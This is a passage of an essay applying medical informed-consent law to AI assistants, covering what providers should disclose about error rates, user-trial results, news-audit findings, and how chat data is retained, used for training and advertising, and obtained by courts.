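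Some professional judgement would remain. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the family of a man who had died of a heart condition argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. She had thought them inappropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was unclear, and a responsible body of doctors agreed with her. The court held that a doctor may judge which alternatives are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. If she properly narrows ten possible treatments to four, she must explain the four but needn't mention the other six. The court also approved an earlier ruling that professional expertise determines which risks a doctor should have known about, but judges decide whether she should have told the patient about them.

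This division would work fairly well for an assistant's errors. Engineers could testify about which weaknesses a competent provider would have found in testing, and a court could decide which of these weaknesses users needed to know about. It works less well for alternatives, because a general assistant gives advice in many fields and belongs to no profession. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, point out that a chatbot's answer about reproductive health can be accurate but unbalanced and may omit relevant alternatives. Presumably doctors should judge which alternatives belong in such an answer, even though no doctor gave it.

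### What the assistant remembers

The part of the Australian and British test that concerns the particular patient matters more when an assistant has memory. The provider may then have months of a user's medical history, worries and plans on file, whereas without memory it can know little about her beyond what she types in that conversation.

Some of what an assistant knows about a user would affect what must be disclosed even under *Canterbury*. If a woman has told the assistant that she has a heart condition, a reasonable person in her position would want different warnings about strenuous exercise. Other details matter only because of her own values. If she has often said that she dreads losing her voice, the provider may have to mention a small risk of hoarseness that most people would ignore.

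A provider could reply that it doesn't know any of this, since no employee has read her conversations. That defence seems weak to me in principle, because the test also covers what a doctor *should* know.

A company that uses its stored notes about a user to suggest restaurants can hardly claim that it is unable to use them when a warning is due. But requiring providers to use these notes might tempt them to store less so that they have less to disclose. It could also produce warnings that don't apply to the user, because someone who asked about heart failure may have been asking for her mother.

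### Three questions to one assistant

Suppose a woman making pancakes asks an assistant that has no information about her what she can use instead of buttermilk. It suggests milk with a little lemon juice. If this is wrong, she gets flat pancakes. Even if one substitution in five failed, a reasonable person wouldn't want a warning before each one, so the assistant has nothing material to disclose. But if she had said she was severely allergic to nuts and it suggested a packaged substitute, the fact that it can't see the ingredients on the packet would be material.

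Next she asks how much notice she must give to leave her flat at the end of June. The assistant says one month, but her lease requires two, and the mistake costs her £1,000 in extra rent. The answer depends on local law and on a lease the assistant hasn't seen, and that is material. She could instead read the notice clause in five minutes. If one such answer in fifty is wrong, relying on it costs her £20 on average, which is more than most people would pay to avoid five minutes' reading. If she were asking how long she had to challenge an eviction, she could lose her home through the same mistake, and she would also need to know where to get advice that day.

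Suppose a user's chest feels tight at eleven at night, and she asks an AI assistant whether it can wait until morning. The assistant says yes, an answer that is right 999 times in 1,000. In the remaining case, the user may die. As in *Montgomery*, there is a small risk of catastrophe and an alternative that is a minor burden by comparison, here a night in a hospital waiting room. It is material that the assistant can't examine her or test her heart, that waiting could be fatal if the cause is serious, and that emergency services can check tonight.

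The disclaimer under the text box is the same for all three questions. She doesn't need it for the pancake question, and it leaves out nearly everything that matters for the other two.

### Exceptions to the duty

Doctors may treat a patient without a discussion in an emergency, such as when the patient is unconscious and delay would be dangerous. Assistants have no close counterpart to this exception, because someone who can type a question can read a warning. But the reason for the exception, that talking takes time, also applies to assistants, so an assistant should tell the woman with chest pain to call for help before it explains its limits.

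Doctors may also withhold a risk if they reasonably believe that hearing about it would seriously harm the patient's health. Courts call this the therapeutic privilege or exception, and they keep it narrow. Spence and McLellan both feared that a warning would lead patients to choose differently, and the courts held that this didn't justify withholding it. In *Rogers*, Justice Gaudron would have confined the exception to emergencies and to patients who couldn't take in or properly weigh the information. A provider that left out a warning because it might drive users away would have a weaker case than either doctor, since both believed that silence was good for the patient. A provider also can't easily judge whether a warning would seriously harm a particular user, as the exception requires.

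The patient's choice not to know is the part of the standard that applies most readily to AI assistants. According to the UK Supreme Court, a doctor needn't discuss risks with someone who makes it clear that she would rather not, just as a person may ignore the leaflet in a box of medicine. A user who is tired of reminders to see a doctor could reasonably switch them off. But she has to make that choice clear, and clicking past a page of terms doesn't do that. She may also want no reminders when she asks about recipes or minor aches, without having thought about chest pain.

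Providers would probably rely most on the exception for common knowledge. Under *Canterbury*, a doctor needn't mention dangers that people of average sophistication know about, such as infection after surgery, or dangers the patient has already discovered. A provider could argue that everyone now knows chatbots make mistakes. If so, that mostly shows the usual disclaimer is redundant. In 1959 everyone knew that surgery was dangerous too, but the court didn't treat the risk of paralysis after a laminectomy as common knowledge. Similarly, a user may know that assistants make mistakes without knowing which subjects they handle badly, or that a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one.

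### Would the warning have made a difference?

To win damages, a patient must show that the doctor left out a material risk, that the risk occurred and harmed her, and that a warning would have changed her decision. In *High Court warns of the 'retroscope' in informed consent cases*, Skene (2001) discusses *Rosenberg v Percival*, an Australian case about a jaw disorder that followed surgery. She separates whether the risk was material from whether the patient would have refused the operation if she had known about it.

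The second question is hard to answer honestly in hindsight, because a patient who has been paralysed will naturally believe that she would have refused. Robinson therefore asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, and treated the patient's own testimony as relevant but not decisive. The High Court of Australia later observed that causation was not seriously in question in Whitaker's case, because the trial judge accepted that she would have refused the surgery. The British court asked what Montgomery herself would probably have done. Its best evidence came from McLellan, who had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean.

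A user would have to show that a proper warning would have stopped him from relying on the answer. This is plausible for the tenant, who had only to read her lease, but harder to show for someone who had already ignored several similar warnings. A provider could produce better evidence than a doctor can. It could show a warning to half of its users and count how many more of them checked the answer or sought help than in the other half. The result would be better evidence of what a prudent user would do than of what the person suing would have done, so it fits Robinson's test better than the British one.

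Saved conversations would also settle disputes about who said what, provided the user can get hold of them. In *Montgomery*, for example, the trial judge didn't believe the patient's evidence that she had asked about the risks of a vaginal birth.

But the causation rule is a poor guide to what providers should do, because it determines only who gets compensation. If the woman with chest pain waits until morning and turns out to have indigestion, she has no claim, but she still took a risk nobody had explained to her.

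### The objection that there is no reasonable user

A doctor informs one patient at a time, but an AI provider may have a billion users, including cardiologists, twelve-year-olds and people who read the language badly. A critic could say that "the reasonable user" is therefore a fiction, and that any list of material facts will be too long for some people and too short for others.

This is a good objection to a single disclosure at sign-up, when the provider knows almost nothing about what the user will ask, but it is much weaker once she has asked something. The courts asked what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know, not what the average member of the public would. An assistant can learn a good deal about the user's position from a question about chest pain at eleven at night. If it needs to know more, it can ask how old she is and whether the pain spreads to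 her arm. The British court similarly described the doctor's role as a dialogue.

Medicine also has mass products. The UK Supreme Court noted that the law requires information sheets for medicines and assumes that ordinary people can understand them. A manufacturer writes one leaflet for everybody, with separate warnings for pregnant women or people with kidney disease. An assistant could show each warning only to the people it concerns.

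A provider with many users can be expected to know about rarer risks than a surgeon would. A surgeon might never see a complication that occurs once in 14,000 operations. If an assistant answered a million questions of some kind each week and made a dangerous mistake at that rate, about 70 people would get a dangerous answer every week. The risk is no more significant to one user, who still faces odds of 1 in 14,000. But the provider would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the mistake, and there is a stronger case for fixing the fault instead of warning people about it.

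The critic is right that a standard tied to each user's position would be less predictable than a fixed sentence under a text box. The British judges heard the same complaint from the doctors' side. They accepted that their test would make litigation harder to predict, and thought this tolerable because the test would protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. Providers might respond by attaching warnings to everything, which would help nobody. In *McCulloch*, the UK Supreme Court endorsed the British Medical Association's point that too much information can be as unhelpful as too little. If a provider put five caveats on the pancake recipe, the user would be more likely to skip the warning about her chest.

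## Telling users about limits and error rates

The most obvious thing to tell users about an assistant is how often it is wrong. A provider would have several accurate error rates to choose from, some more than twice as large as others.

### One test, several error rates

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its questions cover fields such as business, health, law and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model answered 46.9 percent of the questions correctly and 26.5 percent wrongly, and declined 26.6 percent. A more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, answered 73.4 percent correctly and 20.9 percent wrongly, and declined 5.7 percent.

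| Measure | Calculation | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct ÷ all questions | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Errors among all questions | Wrong ÷ all questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Errors among attempted answers | Wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 36.1% | 22.2% |
| "Hallucination rate" | Wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 49.9% | 78.6% |

The definition in the last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which counts partial answers along with declined ones. Sonnet 5's hallucination rate of 50 percent means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time and declined or answered only partially the other half. Someone who hears only the rate will probably think that half of what the model says is false.

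These rates are useful to different people. Someone choosing an assistant might look at how often it errs across all questions and how often it declines to answer. Someone who already has an answer should look at the error rate among attempted answers, because the model didn't decline her question. On this test, 36 percent of the answers Sonnet 5 attempted were wrong. The hallucination rate matters to someone who wants to know whether the assistant declines questions it can't answer correctly.

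The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. Mythos 5 makes fewer errors than Sonnet 5 by the second and third measures, but has a much higher hallucination rate. It answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to get wrong, but it attempts most of those instead of declining to answer. A company selling either kind of model could truthfully advertise the measure that makes its own look better.

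Newer models show the same pattern. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the new scores can't be compared with those in the table. On the revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, or roughly 24 percent of those it fully attempted. Its hallucination rate was about 69 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. Its net score was not among the three highest, so it probably answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined most of the rest.

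A reasonable user's preference between the bolder model and the more cautious one depends on how much a mistake would harm her. The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering changes its expected score by *p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. By this measure, a model that is 51 percent sure should answer, which is reasonable when the user wants a substitute for buttermilk. But if a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). For example, if wrongly telling someone with chest pain to wait does 99 times as much harm as correctly telling her to wait does good, the assistant should be more than 99 percent sure before telling her to wait.

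A provider can also improve most of these figures without making the assistant more knowledgeable. Accuracy goes up if the assistant guesses at every question, and errors disappear if it declines them all. Anthropic reports a small shift of this kind between two of its models. Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A law that required providers to publish one error rate would encourage them to optimise that rate.

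None of these figures is the chance that a user's next answer will be wrong, because the models had no web search, which many assistants now use, and the questions are harder than most of what people ask. Printing "26.5 percent of answers are wrong" under the text box would needlessly alarm the woman making pancakes and wouldn't help her judge an answer about chest pain. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its results, but they appear on page 88 of a document of more than 140 pages. A user who got that far would also read that something went wrong in the second half of Sonnet 5's training, which may partly explain its score.

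### When people use the model

A test of a model by itself leaves out the user, who has to describe her problem and decide what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the user makes.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right response to each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Then 1,298 UK adults each played the patient in one or two scenarios. They had to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered.

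The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response and significantly worse at naming a condition, which the control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing.

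Information got lost in both directions between users and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, well below their scores when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. Users also left roughly half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only about a third of them correct, and users chose among them hardly better than chance.

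Two people described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in similar words, including the stiff neck and the sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked about this, but a patient who doesn't know that it matters has no reason to bring it up.

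The trial has limitations. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have more knowledge and may produce better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too. The participants got £2.25 each to imagine they were ill, and may have made less effort than a frightened person would. This was also true of the control group, so the comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than the absolute percentages. It would be unfair to quote 34.5 percent as the success rate of people using an assistant today.

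The gap between how well the model performs and how well its users perform is the more lasting problem for disclosure, because the usual tests did not predict it. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a topic while people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their results in a given scenario didn't predict how often real people would name one.

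So an accurate benchmark score can badly mislead a user about her own risk. In the trial, people who asked a model about symptoms had about a one in three chance of finding out what might be wrong. If one of these providers had accurately told a woman with a headache that its model identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, she would naturally have taken that figure as her own chance.

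The contraceptive pill fails much more often in "typical use", when women sometimes forget to take it, than in "perfect use", so doctors distinguish between the two. An assistant's benchmark result is like the perfect-use figure. A reasonable patient deciding whether to rely on the pill would want to know the typical-use figure, and someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant would likewise want to know how often it fails in ordinary use.

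To give users that figure, a provider would have to run trials with real people, which takes more work than running a benchmark but is still practical. Payments to the 1,298 participants totalled less than £3,000. The doctors' time and the software would cost more, but still very little for a company with a billion users.

### Audits of news answers

News is easier to check than medical advice, because an auditor can compare an answer with published reports. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31 percent, and major problems with accuracy in 20 percent.

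The results in *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), look much better. For two weeks in February 2026, researchers turned each day's reporting from six regional BBC services into multiple-choice questions and put 2,100 questions to each of six chatbots. The chatbots got about 12 percent of the 12,600 answers wrong. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got only 4.4 percent wrong.

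The two audits tested different chatbots and counted different things, so their results don't show that assistants became four times as reliable in a few months. The journalists judged the whole written answer, including its sources, so an answer with the right facts and a bad citation could count as a failure. The Stanford researchers counted only whether the chatbot picked the right option. When they had the chatbots answer in their own words, absolute accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent. People who ask an assistant about the news don't normally supply four options, so the lower accuracy is closer to what they would get.

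The researchers also tested questions that contained a mistake. Users often misremember a name or a date. On the ordinary questions about the United States and Canada, four leading chatbots got between 88 and 96 percent right. When the researchers added one false detail to each question, Grok 4 got 70 percent right, but GPT-5 got only 19 percent.

Providers can fairly object to parts of both audits. Journalists have an interest in showing that assistants are a poor substitute for journalism. The Stanford audit used the BBC as its answer key, although the BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened to sue AI companies that ignore the restrictions. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Stanford HAI accepts that the test disadvantages companies that respect these restrictions. The audit also sent all its questions from servers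 in the United States, which may have made English-language sources more prominent.

These are good reasons not to use the audit to rank the companies' engineers, but they matter less for disclosure. If an assistant gives a user the wrong casualty figure because its provider has no licence to read the best source, the figure is still wrong. Even if the user approved of the provider's reason, she would still want to know that the assistant can't access the BBC's reporting.

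A stronger objection is that audits go out of date. Anthropic made Sonnet 5 the default model on its free and Pro plans on June 30, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026), and announced a successor 90 days later, on September 28 (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026). The Stanford researchers published their results about a hundred days after they finished asking questions. By the time independent auditors have measured an error rate, many users may be talking to a different model. Providers have access to a new model before anyone else, so they could avoid this by repeating the same tests before each release and publishing the results with it.

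### Limits that a percentage doesn't capture

Some of an assistant's weaknesses are easier to explain in words than in numbers, and may be more useful to know about.

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, so it can confidently state a law that has since changed. For a tenant asking how much notice she must give, that date would be more useful than an error rate for legal questions. Web search helps, but it introduces other errors. In over 70 percent of the wrong answers in the Stanford audit, the chatbot had either failed to find relevant material or relied on a source that covered the same topic with different facts. When a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always gave the right answer. Users would therefore benefit from knowing whether the assistant searched for a given answer and what it found.

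Assistants also work better in some languages than in others. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 acknowledges that quality varies by language, but this is about as informative as "can make mistakes". The Stanford results are more specific. Average accuracy was between 88.9 and 91.3 percent for five of the BBC services and 79.3 percent for the Hindi one. The chatbots understood Hindi well but had trouble finding articles in it, and often answered from English sources without making the switch clear. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian. The BBC's Hindi article said 7 percent, but a chatbot found an English website that said 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10.

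The average error rate in this audit was about 12 percent, but people asking in Hindi got wrong answers about 21 percent of the time. If a provider gave everyone the average, it would understate the risk to people asking in Hindi and slightly overstate it for everyone else. The provider knows which language a user is writing in, so it could easily give each group its own figure, in its own language.

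An assistant's tone can mislead people too. When a doctor hesitates, her patient learns something about how sure she is, but a user can learn much less from an assistant's tone. Two participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The provider can tell users that tone is poor evidence of accuracy, but it would be better to train the assistant to sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

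Finally, the answer depends on how the user frames the question. Some participants in the medical trial asked closed questions, such as whether a symptom could be due to stress, which narrowed the model's answers. A man who asks whether his chest pain is stress may get a good explanation of stress but hear nothing about other causes. The Stanford audit suggests that assistants can notice a bad premise and still be misled by it. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80 percent of the false details the researchers had inserted, but gave the right answer only 55 percent of the time. Companies' training methods can also make an assistant too ready to agree with its user. Telling users to describe their symptoms before suggesting a cause would be more useful than another reminder that the assistant makes mistakes.

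### Benefits and alternatives

Like a patient considering surgery, a user deciding whether to use an assistant needs to know the benefits and the alternatives as well as the error rate. If a provider disclosed only the error rate, some users would give up a tool that was better than anything else they had.

If someone can see a doctor tomorrow, the obvious comparison is between the assistant and that doctor. This comparison is useless to someone who has no doctor, perhaps because she is uninsured or the nearest clinic is three hours away, since it only shows that the assistant is worse than something she can't have. Her real alternatives might be a search engine, a pharmacist, a telephone advice line, a friend who used to be a nurse, or waiting to see if she gets better.

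The control group in the trial by Bean and colleagues provides a comparison fairly close to the one she needs. In 2024, one of the providers could have given her an honest summary: "In a trial, people who used this assistant chose the right level of care less than half the time. People who used a search engine or other sources did about as well." She could read this in a few seconds, though it might not change what she does. She would learn that the assistant hadn't been shown to help with this decision and that a search engine was no safer.

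She would also need to know which kind of mistake is more common. She may die if she stays at home with a bleed in her brain, whereas calling an ambulance for a migraine may leave her with a bill she can't pay. A single error rate doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. In the trial, participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, so the more dangerous mistake was also more common. GPT-4o and Llama 3 users seemed a little more cautious than the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

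Users are unlikely to work out this comparison for themselves. Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a condition, yet they were more willing to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. They never saw how they would have done with a search engine. A provider therefore can't use customer satisfaction to justify leaving the comparison out.

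She might do considerably better with an assistant than with a search engine if she told it everything relevant and followed its advice. GPT-4o chose the right response 64.7 percent of the time when it had the whole scenario, compared with 43 percent for the participants overall. A provider that wants to claim this benefit should tell her what to include, such as when the pain started, how quickly it came on and where it hurts, or, better still, have the assistant ask. But Llama 3 was right only 48.8 percent of the time with the whole scenario, so good instructions wouldn't have helped its users as much.

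Other benefits are harder to measure. An assistant is available at night, costs little or nothing, and can explain a hospital letter as many times as the user needs. These are reasons to use an assistant even if it is no more accurate than a search engine. A fair disclosure would mention them, but it shouldn't present them as evidence that the advice is good.

The British results may not apply elsewhere. The control group could use a reliable public website in their own language, and their five possible responses corresponded to services in a public health system. A farmer in Bihar who reads only Hindi may have much worse alternatives, but the assistant may also be worse in Hindi, at least if it has to look something up. It could be much better than what he has now, or it could be dangerous to trust, and a trial in Britain or a benchmark in English can't show which.

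If a provider doesn't know its assistant's error rate, it should tell the user so. The user can still give informed consent. Volunteers in drug trials agree to take medicines whose effects are uncertain, and their consent can be fully informed as long as the investigators have told them about the uncertainty.

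## Telling users what happens to their data

A user who wants to know what will happen to a message has to look through several documents and may still not find out. This should be the easy part of disclosure, because a provider knows what it does with users' messages, even though it can't tell which answers will be wrong.

### One message

Suppose a father in Ohio whose marriage is ending types into the free version of ChatGPT, "I've started drinking again. Can my wife use that to get custody?" He hasn't told anyone about the drinking.

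When a user sends ChatGPT a message, OpenAI stores it in his account until he deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted message disappears from his screen immediately and is removed from the company's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already separated it from his identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. If he uploaded a file, such as a letter from his wife's lawyer, ChatGPT may have saved it separately, in which case deleting the conversation does not delete the file. A temporary chat stays out of his history, though OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days, and he has to choose this option before he types the message.

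ChatGPT may also remember the drinking in later conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI turned personalisation on by default and told users that ChatGPT could draw on memories when it sent searches to outside search companies. If he later asks for a family lawyer in Columbus, the search could in principle reflect what he wrote about alcohol.

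Providers also run software that looks for signs of danger or abuse. It probably wouldn't flag a question about custody, but it might flag a furious remark about his wife. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years, and the scores the software gave them for up to seven. A provider may also pass an alarming conversation to the police. In Part 2 of the same study (June 2026), Christakis notes that companies mostly make these decisions in private, and that outsiders can see almost nothing of the criteria, the number of referrals or the error rate.

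People may read the message too. OpenAI allows some of its staff and contractors to look at users' content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It restricts and logs this access, and it warns users: "Please do not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used." The warning is candid, but users may need to share sensitive information to get help, as patients do with a doctor. Christakis points out that a task force of European data-protection authorities has said companies may not shift their legal responsibilities onto users by making users answerable for what they type.

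If the father hasn't changed his settings, OpenAI may train later models on the conversation. He can switch this off and keep his chat history. But Christakis found that if the father then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training despite the opt-out, though he would probably think he was rating only that reply.

He may also see ads, which OpenAI began testing on its free and cheapest paid plans in the United States on February 9, 2026. By default, OpenAI could use past chats and memories to choose them. The company said it gave advertisers only aggregate results and kept ads away from sensitive topics, so he shouldn't see a rehab clinic's ad under his question.

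### What the policies allow

King and colleagues hand-coded 28 documents, including privacy policies and help pages, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the documents dated from May 2025, and the coding categories were based mainly on California's privacy law. The researchers concluded that all six companies trained on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was thinner, because its written policies didn't mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot itself. The companies generally didn't train on business customers' chats by default. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

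Christakis compared five services in February 2026 and examined their settings and help pages as well as their policies, because the policies often omit important details. Both studies show what companies have told the public, so they could not detect whether a company breaks its own rules or treats data more carefully than it promises.

The information in the table dates from February 2026, except for ChatGPT's retention rule, which is from autumn 2026, and Gemini's 18-month figure and everything about Meta AI, which are from 2025.

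| Assistant | Training on chats | Can the user switch it off? | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Yes, without losing chat history | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Gemini | On by default | Yes, but new chats no longer stay in the history | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed |
| Claude | On by default | Yes | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off |
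| Grok | On by default | Yes | About 30 days after deletion |
| DeepSeek | Allowed; default unclear | In theory, but the steps are unclear | Unclear |
| Meta AI | On by default | No clear way | No fixed limit |

Claude's retention periods apply to Anthropic's internal systems, and a user can end the five-year period early by deleting the conversation. Google disconnects a Gemini chat from the user's account before a reviewer sees it, and keeps the reviewed copy for three years even if the user deletes the original. A Gemini user who wants to return to last week's conversation must also leave on the setting that permits training, so it is hard to tell whether someone who leaves it on agreed to the training or just wanted her history.

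Removing an account name gives limited protection when the text itself contains identifying details. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors said they routinely saw identifying information, and the journalists identified at least one user from the material.

### Two changes to the terms

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic didn't train on consumers' chats unless they chose to allow it or sent feedback, and this attracted people who cared about privacy. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats unless users opted out. Existing users saw a screen asking them to accept new terms, with a switch labelled "Help Improve Claude" already on. Christakis gives September 28 as the deadline. Anyone who clicked "accept" and left the switch on agreed both to training and to a retention period about sixty times as long as before.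 If they later reopened an old conversation, the new setting applied to it too, although they had written it under the earlier policy.

Christakis considers this one of the more visible opt-outs among the services he studied. It was fairly good as a notice but weaker as a request for consent, because people who don't opt out may be willing or may just be in a hurry. A hospital would have the same problem if it gave patients a form with the box for a research study already ticked.

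On October 1, 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they saw on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It began notifying users on October 7. Meta's example was someone who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for boots. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target advertisements, and it left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first. Elsewhere, Meta offered no switch to turn this use off, though users who objected could adjust their general ad preferences or stop talking to Meta AI. Meta notified users of the change but could make it without their agreement.

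### Data-protection consent and medical consent

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a demanding standard for consent. People must give it freely, for a specific purpose, after being told the relevant information, and through a clear action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. They can withdraw consent at any time, and the company must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing.

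On paper, the GDPR's consent rules are stricter than those for medical consent in some ways. A hospital, for example, has no general duty to make refusing as easy as signing. But the GDPR sets a lower standard for understanding. A company can usually comply by presenting the information clearly, without checking whether any particular user understood it.

The larger difference is that a surgeon normally has to stop if the patient doesn't consent, whereas a company may not have to. Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. A company can instead claim a "legitimate interest", which requires it to weigh its purpose against the person's rights. King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that mentioned the GDPR claimed this ground. In Europe, then, a switch for model training may only let users object to something the company believes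 it can do without their consent.

That is harder to defend when the subject is sensitive. If the father lived in Lyon, his drinking would probably count as health data, which the GDPR allows a provider to process only with explicit consent or under another specific exception. A provider can't easily separate such messages from the rest, because people mention their health while asking about something else.

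The father's message also concerns people who haven't consented. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) lists "group consent" among the problems of adding AI to private messaging, along with how specific a permission is and how people manage it over time. A patient's consent covers her own body, but when the father describes his marriage, he discloses facts about his wife and about children for whom a parent would normally have to consent.

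### Why withdrawal may come too late

Withdrawing consent can't undo an operation that is already over, and training on a conversation is similar.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, software adjusts them slightly after each batch of text so that the model predicts that text better. The father's message would change a great many of these numbers, and other texts would change the same ones. No entry contains his message, so nobody can look it up and delete it. The company could be sure of removing its influence by training the model again without it, but doing this for every user who changed his mind would be prohibitively expensive. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that such a method has removed every trace.

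Opt-outs therefore apply mainly to the future. Anthropic, for instance, tells users that opting out stops it from using their new chats for training, but may not affect training already under way or models it has already trained.

How much this matters depends on whether the model could reproduce the message. Christakis describes research by Cooper and colleagues (2026), who got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, and Grok 3 to reproduce 70.3 percent, by asking the models to continue passages from it. But the researchers knew how the book began, and copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. The father's message probably appears only once, and a stranger wouldn't know how it began. Christakis also says publicly documented cases of mainstream chatbots revealing someone's identifiable chats seem limited. The stored copy is almost certainly the greater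 danger to him. Even so, a reasonable user might find it significant that he can't fully take back this permission, and he needs to know that before the training starts.

### Courts and police

If the father had asked a lawyer the same question, attorney–client privilege would normally have kept the conversation out of court. Doctors also have duties of confidentiality. Christakis explains in Part 2 that a chatbot conversation is legally an ordinary record. The wife's lawyer could demand it in the divorce, and if the father deleted it after the case began, a court might treat that as destroying evidence.

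The leading American decision so far is *United States v. Heppner* (2026). A criminal defendant had used a chatbot to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the charges he expected. Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026) says there were about 31 documents. Judge Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, held that the documents were not privileged and called the issue a question of first impression nationwide. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) answers "Yes" to the question of whether the other side in a lawsuit can obtain such conversations.

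The law is not fully settled. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit, and the ruling in another case, *Warner*, conflicts with *Heppner* on whether using an AI tool forfeits that protection. Neither trial court's decision binds courts in the rest of the country. Both disputes involved people preparing for litigation, however, and someone who is just confiding in an assistant would have trouble qualifying for protection under either rule.

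Lawsuits between other parties can also affect what happens to users' data. The New York Times and others sued OpenAI over copyright, and in 2025 a court ordered the company to keep consumers' chats, including those they had deleted. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives OpenAI's side, calling the demand an overreach. It says the order ended on September 26, 2025, but that OpenAI was still storing some data from April to September. In December the court ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and within three months the demand had grown past 100 million, with identifying details removed. The promise to delete chats within 30 days "unless" the law required otherwise was accurate, but few users would have guessed that a newspaper's copyright claim could trigger the exception for almost everybody.

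Police can also seek conversations with subpoenas, court orders and warrants. The digital-rights group EFF argues that police should need a warrant for chat logs, because people reasonably expect them to be private. Christakis warns of "reverse-prompt" warrants, which would require a provider to identify anyone who had typed a particular prompt. Someone could then come to the attention of the police because of what they asked.

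### Is privacy consent a fiction?

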